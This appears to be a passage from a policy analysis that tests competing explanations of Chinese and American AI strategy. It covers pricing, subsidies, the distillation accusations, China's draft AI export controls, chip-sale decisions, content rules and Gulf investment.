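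The recoupment test works differently when a state is paying. In an American court, having no way to recoup is a defence, because a rational company wouldn't take losses it couldn't recover. But a government that wanted to weaken American labs might consider their decline worth the money and never try to earn it back. If a company kept selling below variable cost with no plausible path to profit, and a state covered its losses, that would be strong evidence for version A of the damage explanation. The published accounts don't show this pattern, although they cover only two companies.

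### Other reasons for low costs

Chinese developers have worked hard to make models cheap to run. Many use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3 per cent, for each token. It still needs enough memory to hold them all, but it needs far less computation than if it used them all. MERICS observes that many Chinese companies settle for decent rather than leading performance and concentrate on efficiency. The price war at home pushes them to pass the savings on to customers. Mo and Baptista report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices in August 2026, the same month that Zhipu released a model at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

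Subsidies are harder to judge because they can hide underpricing from a cost test. Suppose that serving a million tokens costs $1.30 and a province pays $0.50 of it. The company's accounts show a cost of $0.80, so a price of $1.20 passes the Areeda–Turner test even though it is below the full cost of $1.30. A training subsidy doesn't change the serving cost, but it reduces the number of tokens the company must sell to recover its training costs. If a voucher covers 30 per cent of a $200 million training bill, the company recovers its share after 350 trillion tokens instead of 500 trillion.

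Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, mainly reduces development costs. Kotasthane and colleagues list it alongside efficient design as a reason Chinese models are cheap to train. It can also reduce serving costs by helping a small model perform almost as well as a large one.

### The distillation dispute

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using elaborate methods to extract its models' abilities. Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of doing the same to Claude. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Mahmood (2026) in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, the labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

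The White House took up the accusation in April, when a memo by Michael Kratsios described deliberate, "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities based mainly in China (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless. The dispute grew in July after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and American officials threatened sanctions. On 27 July, the Chinese commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that harmed China's interests (Reuters, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'*, 2026).

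Anthropic's figures are specific, and it can see its own customer records, so large-scale use through false accounts probably happened. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it identified them. The brief Chinese denials don't address the account figures. This activity is also hard to separate from ordinary use. Kyle Chan compared the task to finding needles in "an enormous haystack".

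The figures don't show how much the Chinese companies gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $800,000, or 0.4% of a $200 million training bill. The 32 billion tokens would also be less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. But a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code.

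Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, argues that independent innovation would be unlikely to keep Chinese models so consistently about seven months behind American ones, whereas distillation would naturally produce such a lag. But a chip shortage or learning from published research could also cause a steady lag, and Mahmood acknowledges that the effect of distillation on Chinese progress is hard to estimate. The testimony also calls the campaign state-backed, but its clearest evidence of a link to the Chinese state is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing documents about Google's AI systems. That was a separate crime, and it doesn't show that officials told MiniMax to open accounts with Anthropic.

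If the accusations are true, some Chinese companies broke their suppliers' rules to catch up cheaply. A company might do this for profit, to help its country become self-reliant, or to attack American labs on the state's behalf, so distillation does little to show which motive a company had. An instruction from a ministry, or state money paid specifically for distillation, would show that the state was involved, but the aim might still be to catch up rather than to do damage.

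The distillation accusation also weakens the case for predatory pricing. If distillation saved Chinese developers much of the cost of building their models, their low prices are more likely to cover what they spent. A developer could still copy cheaply and sell below serving cost, but the accuser would need separate evidence of the copying and of the below-cost pricing. A company that trains on Claude's answers also benefits when Anthropic keeps releasing better models, and it would lose that benefit if Anthropic went out of business.

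## What a state gives up: China's controls on exporting AI

A government's motives are clearest when it has to choose between two things it wants. Beijing made several such choices at once in October 2026, when it proposed rules on which AI technologies Chinese companies may export.

### Signals, indices and costs

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about a state's intentions. Signals are statements or acts whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or a speech about peace. Honest and deceitful governments can send the same signals, so the receiver has to decide whether to trust the sender. Indices are behaviour that observers believe a state couldn't easily produce unless it had a particular intention or ability, such as building large numbers of tanks. Jervis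 warned that a state can try to fake indices too if it knows which ones its rivals are watching.

James Fearon, another political scientist, explained in 1997 how a government can make a signal believable by accepting a loss or the risk of one. It can sink costs, which means giving up something now that it won't get back, such as the money it spends mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, in which case it loses nothing as long as it keeps its word.

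What a government gives up is evidence of its intention only if the loss is large enough to deter a government without that intention. Suppose a country that refuses foreign chips loses 6 units of output. A government that fears being cut off values a domestic chip industry at 10 units, and one that cares only about growth values it at 3. Only the first will refuse the chips, so an observer can infer its motive from the refusal. If refusing means losing only 2 units, both governments will refuse, and the observer can't tell which motive a government has.

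*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies these ideas to AI. It also discusses costs that a sender incurs in instalments, and costs that it incurs at the start but can later reduce. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot until other companies had released similar products. Anthropic gave up early customers by waiting, so the delay was better evidence of caution than a statement of safety principles.

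The way to judge a state's motives is to find a decision for which two explanations predict opposite actions, and then check what the state did. It helps to write down the predictions first, because people can make almost any outcome fit afterwards. It also matters who bears the loss, because a regulator's decision that costs Alibaba a fortune but takes nothing from the regulator shows what the regulator wants, but not how much the rest of the government would sacrifice for it.

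### What Beijing proposed

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to it in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26.

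The additions are only a draft, and the ministries took comments on them until 15 November. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to a final text on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). At that pace, the new catalogue would appear in late April 2027.

However, a registration rule is already in force and will last until the final catalogue replaces it. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must tell the commerce ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The rule applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

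An annex sets the thresholds for language models. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article for the magazine South Reviews, a model's core technology is restricted if the developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train the model, if the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if its abilities rank in the world's top ten. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" also need a licence whatever their size, and the ministries would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

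The computing test alone would catch few Chinese models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2, on the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max would take about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 7 per cent of the threshold. The other two tests would therefore catch more models. According to 荣, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so a developer can't always escape the controls by making its model a little smaller.

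How the controls apply to a restricted model depends heavily on how it leaves China. The table follows the ministry's explanation in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster.

| What the Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
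| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Has already published the weights | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights in future | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs a closed model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence needed |

The ministry expects automatic licensing to let companies export almost as soon as they file the paperwork. If that happens, a company will have to apply for permission to install a closed model at one American bank, but will only have to fill in a form to give the same model to everyone in the world.

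On 22 October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported the first registrations. Its *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) says that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had "completed" open-source release and overseas licensing. English reports made this sound more like a favour from the state. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) says the companies obtained "rights", and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) says they won approval. But the announcement requires companies to register and doesn't mention approval. The two registrations show that the new procedure is quick, at least for well-known companies, but not that officials examined the models and decided to send them abroad.

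### From the summer's talks to the October draft

Officials had considered going much further in their summer talks with AI companies. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that the regulators wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's leading start-ups. They discussed limits on downloading weights and on transferring training data abroad, but would still have let foreign customers use the models as a service.

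Their concern about acquisitions arose from the recent case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's investment-review office ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus announced it would remain independent. 荣 says the case pushed Beijing towards permanent rules.

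The Manus decision is a clearer test than the October draft. A government that left AI companies to pursue their own interests would have let the founders and investors profit from the sale. Beijing blocked it, which fits the self-reliance and security explanations. The decision also kept a useful product from an American rival, so it fits version A of the damage explanation too, but Beijing could have objected to a promising company moving to Singapore and selling itself without any plan to ruin Meta.

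Chinese AI companies had more success with the draft itself. Officials started preparing it in the first half of 2026, before Xi praised openness in Shanghai, and consulted leading companies as they worked. Two lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天, a state-linked account, that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns and that officials had kept adjusting the technical thresholds as the industry changed. The account has an obvious reason to portray the process as friendly. Still, the July talks included limits on foreign downloads, while the October draft gives open releases automatic licences, which is the sort of change the companies would have asked for.

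### What each explanation recommended

A state that wanted to bankrupt American labs would make it easy to publish model weights. It would also welcome American cloud companies running closed Chinese models, since that would add to price competition. A state concerned mainly with security would keep its best weights at home, and one seeking self-reliance would care most about keeping technical knowledge and promising companies under Chinese control.

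A state that wanted foreigners to become dependent on its AI and pay later would withhold model weights but still allow paid access, because it can't cut off a customer that has its own copy of a model.

| Explanation | Publishing the best weights | Paid access from abroad | Private transfers and company sales | Fit with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, version A | Remove every obstacle | Keep it cheap | Encourage foreign hosts | Partial |
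| Security | Stop | Limit dangerous uses | Stop | Partial |
| Self-reliance | Allow while it helps Chinese firms | Allow | Control | Good |
| Growth | Allow where it helps industry | Encourage | Sell products, keep the know-how | Good |
| Prestige | Encourage | Favour friendly countries | No clear advice | Good on openness |
| Dependence, then payment | Hold back | Encourage | Control | Partial |
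| Commercial | Leave to firms | Leave to firms | Leave to firms | Good except on transfers |

The draft best fits a government that wants to keep know-how at home while its companies sell products abroad. Beijing already treats other industries this way. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) notes that the solar rules would restrict advanced manufacturing processes but leave companies free to export the panels. API access is roughly the AI equivalent of a solar panel, since customers can use the technology without learning how to make it. In CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the translators interpret Beijing's addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI,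 biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly attribute the controls to China's shift from importing technology to both importing and exporting it.

Open models don't fit this pattern, because publishing the weights gives away much of the know-how. The ministry announced no similar exception for solar companies that want to give away their cell designs. Officials must therefore see some benefit specific to open AI, or have yielded to companies that do. The ministry says it made the exception to support an open-source "ecosystem", which fits the growth explanation. It also promised extra help with technology exports to members of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which fits the prestige explanation.

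The security explanation fits part of the draft. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates and modifies malicious code, and of advanced agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. But a government that put security first would hardly give an automatic licence to a company publishing one of the world's ten most capable models, because foreign armies and criminals could then download it.

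The dependence theory fits the July talks better than it fits the October draft. In July, officials were discussing keeping weights at home and selling services abroad, which is exactly what a state should do according to the theory. The October draft then left the weights almost as unrestricted as before.

Chinese officials may simply have borrowed from a US rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to export the closed weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and would have exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. The Chinese draft has the same computing threshold and is also more lenient towards open weights than closed ones, although it gives new open releases an automatic licence instead of exempting them. The commerce ministry acknowledges that it drew on international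 practice. If officials mostly adapted a foreign template, the details are weaker evidence of their strategy than if they had designed each one themselves.

### Why the draft doesn't settle the matter

The draft's main weakness as evidence is that the state gives up so little under it. In terms of the chip example, it is closer to the case where the state gives up 2 units than the case where it gives up 6. A government running a campaign against American labs could accept a registration form without harming the campaign much. It doesn't need to install closed models on American servers if Moonshot and DeepSeek can go on publishing open ones. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also went public around this time.

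Officials worried about dangerous models and considered limiting downloads, but decided not to. This suggests that they saw enough value in open releases to accept the risk, and it counts against the idea that Beijing merely tolerates openness. A defender of the damage explanation could cite the decision as support, but it doesn't show that the value lies in harming American companies. Growth, prestige and pressure from companies are all reasons to make the same decision, and there is public evidence for each.

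If Beijing had stopped foreign downloads, version A would be hard to defend, because Beijing would have given up the main means of attack its accusers describe. As it stands, the draft makes version A only slightly less likely.

Much also depends on how officials apply the final rules. "Automatic" licences can become slow if the ministry starts asking questions, and a government that wanted to keep a particular model at home could use the registration system to learn of its release in advance. Departments may want different things from the rules. The commerce ministry led the talks, but the planning agency, which had blocked the sale of Manus a few months earlier, also took part.

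### Refusing Nvidia's chips

Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia chips has been a far greater burden on Chinese AI developers than a registration form. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

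The losses can be substantial. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers working at its offices, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The failure delayed the model and gave competitors time to catch up.

Like Beijing's limits on imports of the more powerful H200, these refusals are evidence against a plan to undercut American labs quickly. They also help to distinguish the pursuit of growth from the pursuit of self-reliance, which often lead to the same subsidies. A government that wanted the most productive AI industry possible in 2026 would let developers buy the best chips available. Beijing instead accepted slower progress, as a government would if it expected Washington to cut off supplies again and wanted to give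 Huawei and other Chinese chip makers customers.

The refusals have two other possible explanations. Officials may fear that American chips can be secretly tracked or switched off, and in July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. That fear would explain a ban in government data centres, but it would be a weaker explanation for pressure on ByteDance, which mostly runs consumer apps. Beijing may also have refused weaker chips to persuade Washington to sell better ones. If so, it should have bought the H200 eagerly once it was on offer, but it limited imports instead.

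China lost more by refusing some chips than others, though. It lost little by refusing the RTX Pro 6000D, a weak chip that few Chinese companies wanted, but the H200 was a real loss to developers short of computing power. Much of the loss is also reducible, in Imbrie and colleagues' sense. Each Chinese chip that a developer buys helps fund a better one, and if Chinese chips become good enough, the early losses will look like an investment. A government interested only in growth might therefore make the same choice, but it would have to be very patient and very confident in Huawei to do so while its AI companies were struggling to get enough chips.

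### What the content rules cost

China's rules on generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and complying takes companies time and staff and loses them business. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after the authorities had approved it. A technical standard of February 2024 required developers to maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that officials consider unacceptable. It must also answer at least 95 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by blocking politics altogether.

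Companies retest and filter each new model, so these costs recur. A government interested only in growth would have no reason to impose rules this demanding, and companies would not choose them. The rules are therefore good evidence for the domestic-control part of the security explanation. Officials softened them in 2023 after scholars and companies objected, which suggests that control wasn't their only concern.

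The rules also keep out competitors, which makes them less of a burden. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Baidu's five-month wait hurt it far less than it would have in an open market. By early 2026, hundreds of models had completed registration.

The content rules are very weak evidence of China's aims abroad, because they apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt developers that serve only foreigners. They still have some effect on foreign users, because a developer usually trains one model for everyone, so foreigners get the same refusals. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions the original avoided. Such refusals give foreigners a reason to distrust Chinese models, which a government seeking worldwide adoption would prefer to avoid,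 but China was evidently willing to risk losing some foreign customers in order to control what its own citizens read.

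## The same tests applied to the United States, the Gulf states and Europe

Some of the conduct that critics cite as proof of Chinese hostility is also American policy. The House committees treated the State Council's call for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" as evidence of a plan to make the world dependent on China. The White House made a similar case for American models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), arguing that open models could become "global standards" and therefore have "geostrategic value". A fair test is whether such a statement would seem sinister with the country's name removed. If governments with very different aims all make the same statement, it can't show which aim any one of them has.

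Critics of Beijing suspect a strategic aim behind what looks like ordinary business. Other countries also give reason to suspect the reverse, that strategic language covers a commercial aim. An American company that wants a subsidy or wants to avoid a regulation has good reason to present this as a matter of national security, and so does an official who wants to help it.

### What Washington says it wants

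The Action Plan contains evidence for nearly every explanation. It promises deregulation, retraining and faster adoption, which fit the growth explanation. It calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power, which fits the security explanation, and for selling American AI to allies so that they don't become dependent on rivals. Like China's plans, it doesn't show which aim matters most.

On the same day, President Trump signed an order creating a programme to export American AI. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gives the programme's purpose as supporting the American AI industry, strengthening alliances and securing "continued technological dominance". Groups of companies propose packages including chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees,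 equity investments and political risk insurance.

Political risk insurance and loan guarantees of the kind in this order do not reward a company for selling below cost. The insurance typically pays out if, say, a foreign government seizes a data centre, and a loan guarantee pays out if the borrower defaults. Many countries support exports of aircraft and power stations in the same way. If Beijing issued a similar order, its critics would probably cite it as proof of an economic attack, since a state guarantee against losses on AI exports is one of the things that would support the damage explanation. But a Chinese programme on these terms should be judged in the same way as other countries' export support.

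The programme has attracted a lot of interest. By July 2026 the government had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected 33 groups, one of them involving the software company Salesforce, and promised them priority in export reviews, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reported. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.)

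*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Whether a deal needed state help is a useful test of motive. If Salesforce would have made the same foreign sales without help, the state is endorsing a commercial decision, regardless of the order's language about dominance. The programme would look more strategic if it paid for projects in countries that matter to Washington but companies would otherwise avoid.

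The Genesis Mission is harder to classify. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models for research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and lists scientific discovery, national security, energy and productivity among its goals. The department's laboratories study batteries and new materials, but some also design nuclear weapons. The same computers could serve both kinds of work, so the department's control of the project doesn't show whether the motive is growth or security.

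### Selling chips to China

Chip sales to China are a better test because Washington can't fully satisfy both its security officials and Nvidia. For the period up to August 2025, the table draws on Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration blocks sales of the best AI chips, to keep them from China's military and surveillance agencies |
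| October 2023 | It extends the controls to more chips |
| April 2025 | Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang |
| August 2025 | It announces that it will take 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent |
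| January 2026 | A new rule sets the terms for H200 licences |
| November 2026 | Another rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad |

The January terms appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau, which controls exports for the Commerce Department, used to presume it would refuse such licences but now decides case by case. Nvidia must show that sales to China won't delay any American order. For each chip, it can ship at most half as many units to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep the chips from military users.

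The government collects its 25 per cent through a tariff, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Nvidia has the chips made in Taiwan, but the new licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to pass through America before going to China. The tariff applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges, which include the H200 and a rival chip from AMD, and exempts almost every use inside the United States, so it falls mainly on chips bound for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration taxes the chips as imports.

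It is hard to find a strategic reason for the payment. Nvidia giving the US Treasury a quarter of an H200's price does not make the chip less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. As Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks made a strategic case for selling the chips, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. But a government that believed this should want the chips to be cheap, and a 25 per cent charge gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei.

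The payment also raises little money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A quarter of that is $600 million, while the federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year. The payment's main use may have been to present a concession to Nvidia as a good deal for taxpayers. This fits the commercial explanation, as do the months of lobbying by Huang before the decision.

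However, the government also capped Nvidia's sales, required it to put American customers first, and kept its newer Blackwell chips out of the deal, which it wouldn't have done if it only wanted to please the company. The terms look like a compromise between officials who wanted sales and others who wanted control.

The security language also exempted the January rule from Trump's order requiring agencies to identify ten old rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. The Bureau of Industry and Security classified the rule, which let Nvidia sell better chips to China, as one whose "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". In the Bureau's announcement, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a more commercial reason, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

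American officials were still divided in the autumn. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales quickly. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that in some cases this was over other departments' objections. Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Agencies seldom disclaim authorship of their own rules, so this looks like a sign of disagreement.

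The November rule substantially tightens chip controls. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is only about 760 H200s or their equivalent. Suppliers also need licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on to China. American chip and cloud companies lose business under the rule, as the security explanation predicts. But *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Huang's alleged relationship with a Chinese spy, so officials may also have been protecting themselves.

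By then the H200 trade had largely stopped. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, but Beijing's restrictions are an obvious explanation.

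### Washington as a shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel, the struggling American chip maker, for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was about $24.80. The government had already awarded Intel most of this money as grants to build factories and make chips for defence agencies, but under the new deal it received shares in return.

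Under the deal, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51 per cent. This clause is better evidence of motive than the price is. An ordinary investor might welcome the sale of a loss-making business, but the clause makes such a sale expensive for the other shareholders. That fits a government that wants advanced factories to stay in American hands, as the self-reliance explanation predicts.

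Washington took a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel without a board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Few people would conclude from a stake on those terms that American officials set Intel's prices. A Chinese guidance fund's stake in an AI company doesn't show that Chinese officials set the company's prices either, unless the agreement gives them a say.

### Did companies sell Washington the race?

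Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. It traces the practice to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulating facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

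Defence contractors used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan and linked every proposal to competition with China, including looser copyright rules for training data.

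Transformer also looks at government appointees' ties to the AI industry. Sacks had invested in several AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million.

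In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the idea that countries must give up AI safety rules to win the race, arguing that this would fail even as a security policy. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so any lead a country gained from deregulation would soon disappear. Abiri concludes that the idea survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. That may be so, but officials often believe in bad plans, so they may sincerely support deregulation for security reasons even if it would fail.

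This evidence is convincing about the companies but weaker about the government. A firm that gives the same reason for weapons contracts, new data centres and free use of copyrighted books probably chose that reason because it is persuasive. Kratsios may favour Scale AI's view of China because he worked at the company, or he may have already held that view and joined for that reason.

The best reply to the claim that the government simply follows its companies is that officials imposed controls that cost powerful companies money. The first chip controls came in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and hurt Nvidia's sales in one of its largest markets. Nvidia and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have opposed tighter controls. When the Trump administration halted H20 sales in 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it no longer needed.

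Transformer's answer is that a different group shaped the Biden administration's policy. Several officials behind the 2022 controls had worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. Anthropic supports chip controls, and it gains when Chinese competitors are short of chips. But in October 2022 Anthropic was a small laboratory that had not yet released a product, so its commercial interests can hardly explain the controls. Transformer also discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

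The AI race has served as a justification for both blocking chip sales to China and allowing them, so it can't explain why Washington chose one or the other. The 2022 controls fit the security explanation well. The 2025 decisions on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips fit the commercial explanation better, because the administration reversed course after lobbying by Nvidia, which stood to gain.

### How American policy looks from abroad

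A Chinese analyst could make much the same case against the United States that Peter Burns makes against China. American officials openly seek "dominance" in AI, and Morrison Foerster describes the purpose of US chip controls as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models for "military and civilian purposes". In one respect this evidence is stronger than anything known about Beijing's role in open models, because Washington published the orders, foresaw the harm to Chinese companies and accepted lost sales in order to cause it.

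American officials would reply that harming Chinese AI companies is only a means to military security. If that is true, the controls fit the security explanation better than version A of the damage explanation. But a fair judge has to allow Beijing the same defence. If someone found a Chinese order to undercut American labs because their models might give the American military an advantage, it would prove that China meant to harm the labs, but the main motive would still be security.

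Version B makes no more sense as a plan for the United States than for China, although it can also sound plausible from abroad. American labs sell tools that automate office work worldwide, and Trump's export order lists software engineering first among its examples of AI applications that Washington might help finance. An official in India could call this a subsidised attack on Indian programming jobs. But American companies sell the same products to American employers, and Washington does little to protect its own programmers from them.

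Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had complained of "AI hegemonism", but the complaint was about threatened sanctions over distillation, not lost office jobs, so it doesn't support version B either. Like Xi's speech in Shanghai, it suggests that Beijing worries more about exclusion than about cheap American AI.

Dependence is a more reasonable concern. Most leading American labs sell access and keep their best weights private, as a supplier seeking dependent customers would. Making more money is an ordinary reason to do this, but their customers are still more dependent on their supplier than someone who has downloaded a Chinese model.

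### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and cheap energy but depend on foreign chips. Their main AI investors are state-backed. In Abu Dhabi, the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded the investment company MGX in 2024. In Saudi Arabia, the sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman.

The most obvious motive is to replace income from oil, which still provided about 60 per cent of Saudi government revenue in 2024. Data centres turn cheap energy into a service that a country can sell abroad, and Humain says it aims to make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider of AI after the United States and China. MGX has invested in three competing labs, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, as an investor might well do if it wanted a good return but couldn't tell which lab would win. These investments also make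 the damage explanation very implausible for the UAE, since it would lose money if American labs failed.

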